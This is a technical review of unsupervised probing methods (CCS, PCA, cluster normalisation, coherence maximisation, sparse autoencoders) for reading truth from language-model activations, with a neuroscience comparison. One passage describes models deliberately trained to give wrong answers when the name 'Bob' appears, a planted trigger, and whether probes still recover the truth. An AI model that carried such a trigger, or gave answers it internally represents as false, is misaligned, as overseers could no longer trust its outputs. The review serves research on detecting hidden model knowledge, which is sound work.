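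Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, pointed out that PCA and the clustering variant were nearly as accurate as CCS. Emmons cites accuracies of 69.2% for PCA and 69.8% for the clustering variant, which are 97% and 98% of CCS's 71.2%. A later version of the paper by Burns and colleagues gives 70.1% and 70.2%. These ratios make the methods look closer than they are, since guessing would already score 50%. PCA still achieved 91% or 95% of CCS's gain over guessing, depending on the version.

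The remaining gap may not come from the loss either, because CCS learns the constant b, while the other methods fix their threshold at zero. Emmons suggests comparing AUROCs to remove this difference.

PCA works similarly because it implicitly rewards confidence and consistency too. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

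Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term raises the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Scores of 1 and −1 contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while scores of 1 and 1 contribute 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A feature that both texts share therefore cancels out, and it doesn't lower the CCS loss either. So Emmons's comparison shows that the particular loss adds little, but it doesn't show that opposite scores are unimportant.

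Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict in every case they examined. For example, two methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions if their errors were independent. The extra agreement supports the view that CCS's special loss has little effect. It is weaker evidence about whether the methods detect truth, because two good truth detectors would probably also fail on the same difficult questions.

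More recent results limit the claim that the loss hardly matters. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, compared the methods on Llama-2-7b, using activations either from the answer word or from the full stop after it. The CCS figures are medians over different starting weights (accuracy in per cent):

| Dataset | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop |
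|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

PCA does as well as CCS on activations from the answer word, as Emmons would expect. On activations from the full stop, PCA falls close to chance on three of the five datasets, while CCS remains accurate. On those three datasets, the pair differences must vary most in some direction other than truth. Contrast pairs are therefore not always enough for PCA to find truth, and its success can depend on which token the analyst chooses.

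### Why the confidence term matters

Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with each of the two loss terms alone. On the same five datasets, using answer words, the confidence term gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%. The consistency term, which expresses the logical property that motivated CCS, gave 60% to 70%.

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every text. Schouten and Bloem prevented this instead by fixing the length of θ and excluding directions in which the activations do not vary. With both changes, the consistency term alone still scored only 58% to 74%, so the confidence term must do more than prevent constant outputs of 0.5.

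The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. It favours scores far from 0.5, and if the probe's weight vector θ has a fixed length, the scores can move that far only if the activations extend far along θ. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component. Probes trained with the consistency term alone were nearly orthogonal to the first few components.

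This pull helps exclude directions that are consistent only because the activations hardly vary along them. Every score along such a direction is close to 0.5, so the two scores in each pair sum to about one whatever the direction represents. But the pull also favours any prominent feature over a less prominent truth feature.

Schouten and Bloem therefore propose measuring consistency relative to the variation in that direction. We can express the idea as a ratio, using the weighted sums s⁺ and s⁻ before the probe converts them into probabilities:

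R(θ) = Σ(s⁺ + s⁻)² / Σ[(s⁺)² + (s⁻)²]

The ratio is 0 if the two scores in every pair are exact opposites, 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they are always equal. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change it, so large variance alone does not improve a direction's ratio.

Finding the directions that minimise such a ratio is an eigenproblem, which standard linear algebra solves directly. Unlike CCS, this method doesn't depend on random starting weights. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights averaged 71% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The eigenproblem versions were about as accurate as CCS, and at the full stop they scored 93% or 94% on comparisons, where PCA had scored 56%.

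### Several directions, and no label for truth

Solving an eigenproblem gives a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures its relative consistency. An analyst can use this list to see whether a dataset isolates one contrasting feature or several. Schouten and Bloem found that the datasets on which CCS was unreliable did not isolate just one contrasting feature.

Earlier signs of this appeared in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023), which examined what Burns and colleagues' results supported. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Roger built several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. This problem differs from the one in the theorems because Roger's probes all gave mostly correct answers. They could still disagree on the most important questions, where nobody has reliable labels, and their losses give no basis for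 trusting one over another.

It is also unclear whether the scores are probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues report that *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) improved the accuracy of CCS with probes whose scores clustered around 0.5. If so, a probe can separate true from false texts without giving confident scores, and its scores need not measure how strongly a model believes something.

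Adding more rules from logic would exclude many arbitrary features. One such rule is that the probability of "A and B" should never exceed the probability of A. The animal feature breaks this rule because, if only B mentions an animal, "A and B" gets a score of 1 and A gets 0. But the added rules would not exclude the opinions of a person whose beliefs are consistent, since those opinions obey the same rules as truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth.

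This problem is more serious the more such features a model represents. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns suggested that there might be few enough to list and examine one by one. They disagree, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, which is a reason to expect many such features. Neither side has counted them.

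The same ambiguity affects newer uses of CCS. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 language models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They interpret the scores as a model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. But harmfulness is also a yes-or-no feature, so by the first theorem a probe that assigned "Yes" to every safe statement and "No" to every harmful one would have zero loss, regardless of the model's estimate of their truth.

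As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with a meaningless marker. This worsened the results for models that had separated the two kinds of statement well, which suggests that their scores depended on the meaning of "not" rather than only on an extra word. The control does not distinguish belief from harmfulness, because adding "not" to a harmful statement usually changes both its truth and whether it is harmful.

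## What do unsupervised contrastive methods find when another feature is more prominent?

Many features can give a CCS probe the same low loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one the probe learns. Farquhar and colleagues expected the probe to learn the most prominent feature, the one that accounts for most of the variation among the contrast pairs. To test this, they added a distracting feature to the questions and checked whether unsupervised methods recovered it instead of the correct answers.

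### Random words after film reviews

Their main experiments used activations from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They repeated the tests on two models with 11 billion parameters: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS, PCA and k-means, which sorts the pair differences into two clusters. They used a probe with random weights as the lower reference point and a logistic regression with access to the correct labels as the upper one. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

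In the first experiment, each pair of texts contained the same IMDb film review, with a statement that its sentiment was positive in one text and negative in the other. The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment accurately. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and PCA and k-means now sorted the reviews by the added word. The result for CCS depended on its starting weights, but a substantial number of the 50 CCS probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

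Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so we might expect its effect to cancel out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains why it may not. A model can represent the answer "positive" a little differently depending on which word follows. Suppose that one number in the activation is 1.5 for "positive" and −1.5 for "negative" when the text ends with "Banana", but only 0.5 and −0.5 when it ends with "Shed". Normalisation subtracts the average for each answer, which is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative":

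| Last word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The two values in each pair are now opposites, as CCS requires, but the random word alone determines which text gets the higher value. This number is now the exclusive-or that a linear probe needs to use the word. Suppose another number is 0.3 for true texts and −0.3 for false ones. Within a pair, the first number differs by 1 and the second by 0.6, so PCA picks the first and sorts the reviews by the random word.

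Chinchilla's activations still contained information about sentiment. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the pair differences, the reviews formed two groups by random word, with a weaker grouping by sentiment. Logistic regression still predicted sentiment well, although they measured its accuracy on its own training data.

The effect varied between datasets and models. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a short text, the correct choice was more prominent than the random word in Chinchilla, so PCA and k-means did well. CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the word than the other models, but some of its CCS probes still learned it. These exceptions fit the idea that the methods find the most prominent feature, since they succeed when that feature is the correct answer.

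### Alice's opinion

Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues next added an opinion to the prompt. The prompt described Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. One half of the contrast pair completed the sentence "I think it is" with "positive", and the other half completed it with "negative".

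On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to identify the sentiment. The result no longer depended much on the starting weights of CCS, and it was similar at the other layers tested. One statement of her opinion was also enough to produce this result on T5-11B. The instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL needed a more emphatic prompt, which stated her opinion five times in different words. With that prompt, most methods predicted Alice's opinion, though the CCS probes still differed from seed to seed.

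The methods may have found a representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a much simpler feature would give the same results. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the text that ends with "positive" repeats her word and the other text does not. A feature that depends only on whether the two words match would therefore predict her opinion every time. An experiment in which Alice states her opinion without using either answer word would help distinguish the two explanations.

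The prompt also describes Alice as an expert, so a model that accepted this description should treat her opinion as evidence about the review. A probe that tracked the model's own estimate might then lean towards her opinion too, but this would not explain why its output hardly depended on the review.

*Cluster-norm* found a weaker effect in smaller, newer models. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged only 56% accuracy on sentiment when Alice's opinion was present, but few of the 50 probes predicted her opinion instead. Probes on the other models did so more often, though less often than on Chinchilla.

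### An opinion that the prompt only implies

In the third experiment, the prompt showed three examples of Alice choosing between two topics for a text, but not her opinion on the text being tested. In the modified version, she chose the wrong topic whenever the text was about a company, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which side of each probe meant "correct", so that a probe that followed Alice would be scored as wrong on the texts about companies.

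Almost half of the 50 CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's answer for companies, while CCS still performed well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate for companies, even though the distracting feature was present in the activations. A plot of the activations had four clusters, split by whether the text was about a company and by which choice was correct.

This experiment is also ambiguous. The last line of the prompt is "Alice says" followed by one of the two choices. Given the examples, Alice would say the wrong choice when the topic is a company, so a probe that matches her answers could be correctly classifying whether the whole text is true, even though it misclassifies the topic.

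The result did not carry over to other models. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate on all topics. *Cluster-norm* found no CCS probe on Mistral-7B that followed Alice, and PCA classified the company texts perfectly. Mistral's own answers to those questions did follow her, and their accuracy fell from 96% to 39%. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this kind of success, in which a probe recovers the correct answer when the model's output does not give it. *Cluster-norm* suggests that a model as small as Mistral-7B may not represent Alice's bias clearly enough for a probe to pick it up instead of the correct answer. If so, larger models might be more vulnerable, but the two studies also used different types of model, so they cannot show whether size is the cause.

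### The wording of the question

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the prompt without planting a distracting feature. They asked Chinchilla whether proposed answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to elicit common misconceptions, were true or false. One prompt contained only the question and the answer. Another began with an instruction to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths. A third said the same instruction had been given to a "Professor Smith". The unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, were less accurate with the plain prompt. Differences between prompts were less systematic for the two T5 models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

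Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on such instructions, and that analysts have no principled way to choose a prompt. One possible reply is that the instruction changes what the model computes. If the model considers the literal truth only when instructed to, any probe would have less to find with a plain prompt.

The *Cluster-norm* study provides evidence against this reply. It used a different set of claims, CommonClaim, because it considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and its results on them varied too much to interpret. On Mistral-7B, the accuracies were as follows (in per cent):

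| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instruction | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

A supervised probe could recover the correct answers equally well from all three versions, so the activations contained the answers regardless of the wording. The wording affected only how easily the unsupervised methods found them.

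### More realistic distractors

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on tasks closer to practical use. Besides CCS and PCA, they included methods that only prompt the model, and "easy-to-hard" probes. They trained these probes on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping they would also work on harder questions.

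Their main test used GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems in words. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B saw one correct and one incorrect solution and a claim that the first was more correct than the second. The researchers then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, a distracting feature:

| Feature | Change to the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor's answer agrees with the chosen solution | Most methods lose over 10 points |
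| Punctuation | The chosen solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Most methods stay within 5 points |
| Tense | The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stay within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most prominent feature for the model. This is plausible, but they inferred how prominent each feature was from the drop in accuracy. Measuring how much each feature contributed to the variation in the activations would be a more direct test.

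On two other datasets, the competing features were already in the text. LIAR contains political statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched the leaning labels better, except those from methods that combined many PCA directions.

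The third dataset, Civil Comments, consists of comments from news sites. The question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better. The only exception was a method that repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier answers. On both LIAR and Civil Comments, changing the question usually did not change which feature a method found. Even the easy-to-hard probes, which were trained on correct labels, followed political leaning on LIAR.

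The way an analyst assembles the data can also create a prominent feature. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, hoping methods would give the opinions intermediate scores. On Llama 3.1 70B, CCS instead separated the examples largely by source dataset.

The researchers could detect the failure in all these tests because they had the correct labels. They also used labels to choose the sign of each unsupervised probe, which favours the methods. In practice, analysts would use these methods when they have no reliable labels, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a probe for the wrong feature might then go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

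### Normalising each cluster separately

If a distracting feature divides the questions into groups, one remedy is to normalise each group separately. *Cluster-norm* does this without knowing the groups in advance. It averages the two activations in each pair, which largely cancels features with opposite values in the two texts, including truth. It then clusters these averages and subtracts each cluster's average "positive" and "negative" activations instead of the whole dataset's.

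In the example with "Banana" and "Shed", the first number is always 1.5 for "positive" and −1.5 for "negative" in the "Banana" cluster. Subtracting these averages leaves 0 for every text, so the distraction disappears. The number that represents truth is unaffected, provided that half of the reviews in each cluster are positive. On Mistral-7B, the method raised accuracy on sentiment in all four cases, though by only one point for PCA with Alice's opinion (in per cent):

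| Planted feature | Method | Usual normalisation | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 |
| Random word | PCA | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 |

The method recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all, since logistic regression with labels scored 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. In one model, Phi-2, the method made the results with Alice's opinion worse. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the mathematics problems with a professor's opinion and found no appreciable gain for CCS or PCA. The professor's agreement may not have been prominent enough in the averaged activations to form its own clusters.

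The method also needs the correct answers to be balanced within every cluster, and not only across the whole dataset.

A more basic limitation is that normalising each cluster separately removes only what is constant within it. In the company experiment, Alice's answer can be either the first or second choice, and it is always the opposite of the correct one. Her answer cancels out in each pair's average and remains after normalisation, as truth does. The *Cluster-norm* study acknowledges that its method cannot separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

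### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report more favourable results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight language models on each of 12 tasks, 96 models in all, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the mistake is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so when the prompt contains "Bob", 52 + 31 = 93 counts as true and 52 + 31 = 83 as false.

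Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC for truth of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the same measure for a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 75% when trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The model's output followed Bob's rule, but its middle layers still contained the correct answer in much the same form as in Alice's prompts. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the output instead.

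The unsupervised methods also worked to some extent, but the choice of training questions mattered greatly. These are the shares recovered on Bob's hardest questions (in per cent):

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54 | 15 |
| PCA | 54 | 36 |

Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because an analyst can train them on any questions, including those that nobody can answer reliably. Here, doing so made both methods much worse, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose the sign. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. A likely reason for the decline is that, in Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. Adding Bob's prompts separates the two, so the methods may find the answer the model is about to give instead of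 the correct one. The harder questions may also have contributed.

Varying the prompt wording also made the unsupervised methods fail. When Mallen and colleagues used at least ten different prompt formats with Mistral 7B instead of one, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, and the share that PCA recovered fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on the same contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS to 52% and PCA to 64%. The question may have made truth more prominent relative to the differences in format.

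One advantage of CCS and PCA was that they rarely followed Bob's answers when tested on his questions, whereas supervised probes that worked well on Alice's questions sometimes did. So although CCS and PCA often performed poorly on Alice's questions, their performance there better predicted how they would do on Bob's.

These results show that a planted character does not always mislead an unsupervised probe. But Bob's mistakes come from simple rules, such as checking whether a sentence contains a negation word, and the models learned them in a short round of extra training. A probe could be much more likely to find a character's beliefs instead of the truth if those beliefs were broad and the model had learned them from large amounts of text.

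### Combining probes or adding easy labels

If truth is one of several prominent features, combining many directions might work better than using only the first. Canavan and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 256 PCA directions or random probes. In one version, each probe in turn labels the training set, and its scores keep their sign if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples and are flipped otherwise. In another version, the weights depend on how well each probe does on the labelled number comparisons.

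On LIAR, only the PCA ensembles matched factual accuracy better than political leaning, and no ensemble performed well in every test. Canavan and colleagues also rescaled the probes so that all their scores varied equally, which stopped the most prominent directions from dominating but reduced accuracy on the problems with a professor's opinion. Prominence seems useful as well as misleading, since it also helps distinguish real features from directions along which the activations barely vary.

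Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on the sum of the CCS loss on the difficult questions and a supervised loss on easy, labelled number comparisons. Ideally, the labels would rule out features such as political leaning, and the unlabelled questions would help the probe adapt to the new task. This sometimes helped, but not reliably. Number comparisons don't involve politics, so a direction that combines truth with political leaning could make both losses low. Easy examples in which truth and the distractor disagree would be more useful, but the analyst would need to know what the distractor is to choose them.

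### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the search for a direction with a search for labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, gives each set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α · Σ log P(label | its question and all the other labelled examples) − number of inconsistencies

The first term is high when the language model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single rule. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is 4 log 0.9 ≈ −0.42, compared with about −2.04 if it gives each a probability of 0.6. The second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. The number α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

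The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score improves, and occasionally when it does not. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels. This method beat CCS on all three of their main benchmarks (accuracy in per cent):

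| Benchmark | CCS | Internal coherence maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is the solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 |

On the first two, it came within about a point of training on the correct labels (78.1% and 92.0%). The comparison with CCS is uneven, because CCS trains only a linear probe while the new method retrains the model, but the gap on TruthfulQA is still large. The method also beat human annotators at identifying which of two blog posts was written by a man, with about 80% accuracy compared with their 60%.

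Farquhar and colleagues raised the problem that many prominent features satisfy logical rules. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that mutual predictability addresses it. Their benchmarks do not test this claim, because they contain no added distracting feature. Suppose a professor in the prompt endorses one of two solutions to every mathematics problem. Labels that follow the professor would be easy to predict from one another and would never mark two different answers as correct. The score would not penalise these labels, so they could do at least as well as the true ones.

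Their own test of a hidden preference also shows how much the method relies on prominence. They made pairs of poems in which one poem contained the word "sun", and labeled that poem the better one. The method did no better than chance. Labels based on this word follow a simple rule and are logically consistent, but the model does not associate the word with a good poem. No method could have guessed this preference from the instruction to choose the better poem, so the test is only a limited guide to cases where truth competes with another feature.

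The closest evidence on distractors comes from a method in which Canavan and colleagues repeatedly prompt a model with its own earlier answers. They describe it as an alternative to internal coherence maximisation that needs much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. Its labels did not follow the distractor on Civil Comments, but they still followed political leaning on LIAR. Researchers should run the same tests on internal coherence maximisation before treating it as a solution.

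### Could more consistency rules separate knowledge from simulated beliefs?

CCS uses only one rule from logic. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more rules would exclude trivial distractors such as the random words, but not the beliefs of people the model simulates, since those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

A probe could find a mixture of the model's beliefs and a simulated person's. Suppose a model gives each statement A a probability P(A) and also represents the probability Q(A) that some person would give A. If P and Q both follow the laws of probability, so does any weighted average of them. A loss that measures only violations of these laws is therefore zero for P, Q and every weighted average of the two.

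Real people can hold inconsistent beliefs, which is the best reason to expect some benefit from additional consistency rules. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat may also accept facts about time zones that conflict with that belief. Rules that connect many statements could expose such conflicts and keep the method from selecting that person's beliefs. But a model's own estimates may also contain contradictions. If the model is simulating an imaginary expert with fewer of them, choosing the most consistent feature could favour the expert's beliefs over the model's own estimates.

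Another approach is to require a feature to give the same answer whichever character appears in the prompt. The results with Alice and Bob support this requirement, because the correct answer remained readable in the same form when the name changed. It would exclude beliefs that a model represents only while playing a particular character. But a model might also represent, in every context, what most people believe, since this helps it predict many kinds of text. If so, a widespread misconception would also meet the requirement.

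It is also unclear what counts as the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean whatever in a model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful, and note that researchers have no well-defined way to establish what a model knows. *Cluster-norm* leaves open whether a model's ability to answer a question under any prompt differs from the knowledge of a character it simulates. If the two are the same in some models, no rule could separate them in those models.

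Canavan and colleagues did not test a richer set of rules. Experiments would be needed to show whether such rules work on actual models, whose simulated characters may be incomplete and inconsistent.

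## Do features found without a chosen concept avoid these errors?

The methods described so far start with a concept that the analyst wants to find. Even CCS, which needs no labels, is designed to find truth. If the network does not divide its inputs by the chosen concept, the analyst may find only something that correlates with it. An alternative is to look for patterns in the network's own activity and then ask what they do.

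### Starting from the brain

In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), the neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues for this alternative in brain research. He objects that researchers usually take a word from philosophy or everyday psychology, such as "attention", and search for brain activity that goes with it. We can call this working from the outside in.

Buzsáki imagines a search for the brain's "greediness" areas in which a scan shows changes in three places while people behave greedily. Heart rate or muscle tension might explain the changes, but better experiments could rule that out. Another laboratory could still say that the task measured stinginess or selfishness, because the researchers chose the word "greediness" without evidence that the brain has a separate mechanism for it.

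Buzsáki's real example is the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in the hippocampus. One of his teachers, Endre Grastyán, linked it to cats orienting towards a stimulus, while another, Cornelius Vanderwolf, linked it to voluntary movement in rats. When Buzsáki and others tried to show theta in animals that were not moving, critics replied that the animals were planning to move. After 50 years and hundreds of experiments, researchers had not agreed on a term for the behaviour that goes with theta.

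Buzsáki would start with brain activity and derive the vocabulary from it, an approach now known as "inside-out". He proposes recording many neurons at once and predicting when one of them fires, first from the animal's behaviour and then from the other neurons. If the other neurons predict its firing much better than, for example, the animal's position does, position is an incomplete description of what these neurons respond to.

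Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that Buzsáki is too pessimistic about existing research and that neuroscience should not put the brain first in this way. Inherited terms are also hard to avoid. Buzsáki's own best description of theta is that it accompanies "preparatory" behaviours rather than "consummatory" ones such as eating, and he cites a 1906 book for that distinction.

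### Does decoding show what the brain represents?

Neuroscientists have a dispute similar to the one over probes. In a typical study, people look at images while a scanner measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and a linear classifier learns to predict from these measurements which image a person saw. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. On their definition, a brain state represents something only if it carries information about it and has a function in the brain because of that information.

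Under the dictum, a linear classifier stands in for the way the brain reads its own signals. Ritchie and colleagues object that a classifier will use any difference that separates the images. For example, researchers can decode the orientation of lines from V1, an early visual area whose neurons represent orientation. But those neurons form columns too fine for the scanner to resolve, so the classifier may be using an uneven sample of the columns, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image. Even when the brain represents the decoded property, the classifier may rely on something else.

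Decoding accuracy is also a poor guide to which brain area is mainly responsible for processing a feature. In one study, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion, and others have also found motion easier to decode from V1. An area can also represent information that a classifier fails to decode. Researchers could not decode face identity from scans of certain areas in macaques, although single-neuron recordings showed that those areas represent it strongly.

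The best defence of decoding is that it shows which information is readily available. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that a single neuron could compute the weighted sum that a linear decoder uses. If the decoder succeeds, a later neuron with enough of the same inputs could read the information directly. This is informative because the retina contains all the visual information, but in a form that does not separate categories such as cats and dogs.

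Features found without a chosen concept also require a suitable test. A decoder trained on responses to particular pictures of cats and dogs would recognise new responses to the same pictures, even if they were measured in the retina. If it also works for pictures of different cats and dogs, the measured area probably makes some feature of the categories easy to read. Artificial images with only some of the animals' features could help to identify that feature, which might be the shape of the ears.

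This defence shows that the brain could use the information, but not that it does. Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept that decoding only weakly constrains theories of how the brain computes. Their argument also applies better to recordings of neurons than to brain scans, because no neuron receives voxels as input.

Ritchie and colleagues would keep using decoding but connect it to behaviour through a psychological model. In experiments that one of them worked on, people categorised objects faster when the brain activity was further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard model of decisions predicts. Ritchie and colleagues don't consider a correlation with behaviour sufficient on its own, because an area that isn't the source of the information the brain uses can still carry information that correlates with it.

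Researchers who find a feature without first choosing a concept still have to name it. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that they could describe a brain state that responds to faces as representing "two dots above a curved line", but say "face" because readers understand it more easily. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies that the brain's own ability to discriminate and decode limits the possible descriptions. This reply concerns what the brain itself decodes, and a researcher's classifier doesn't show whether the brain decodes the same information.

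### How far the comparison holds for networks

The main objection to the dictum applies equally to linear probes, which also use whatever separates the labels. The defence is stronger for networks, though. Researchers can record every activation exactly, so the voxel problem has no equivalent, and later layers compute weighted sums of those activations. Researchers can also change one activation and rerun the network on the same input, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living brain. *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, edits Gemma's activations.

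Brain researchers, however, know from other methods that V5/MT+ specialises in motion, so they can recognise when a decoder gives a misleading result. We seldom have independent knowledge like this about a language model. Recording every activation also doesn't solve the problem Buzsáki met with theta, because we can find a pattern in the activations without knowing what it represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

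Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main attempt to work from the inside out with language models. An SAE rewrites each activation x using a few directions from its dictionary d₁, d₂, …:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, and fᵢ measures how active feature i is. It is never negative. In the basic version, training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that computes the fᵢ from x, to lower the average of

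L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given text. Other versions limit how many features can be active at once. No one labels the texts, so a mistaken idea about truth or reasoning cannot influence the dictionary through labels. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept the network itself uses.

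The analyst still chooses the training text, λ and the size of the dictionary. The text matters because a pattern that rarely occurs in it contributes little to the average loss. One SAE for a reasoning model was trained on chat conversations and worked-out reasoning, which may produce different features from general web text. For the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, researchers can choose dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features. If SAEs simply recovered the network's own list of concepts, researchers would not have to choose its length.

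Like PCA, the loss favours features that account for much of the variation in the activations. A large dictionary can also include less prominent features, but the analyst must then choose which of the thousands to examine. The usual method is to compare two sets of texts, such as true and false statements, and select the features whose activity differs most. This requires labels again, and the sets may differ in some way other than the labelled one.

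Finally, each feature needs a description, which another language model often writes from examples of text that activate the feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature had a better description, "mentions of living rooms", and detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the French phrase did not activate it at all. A description can therefore fit every example an analyst has seen and still be too broad.

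### Do SAE features make better probes?

If SAE features matched the network's concepts, a probe that used a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five kinds of ordinary probe, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

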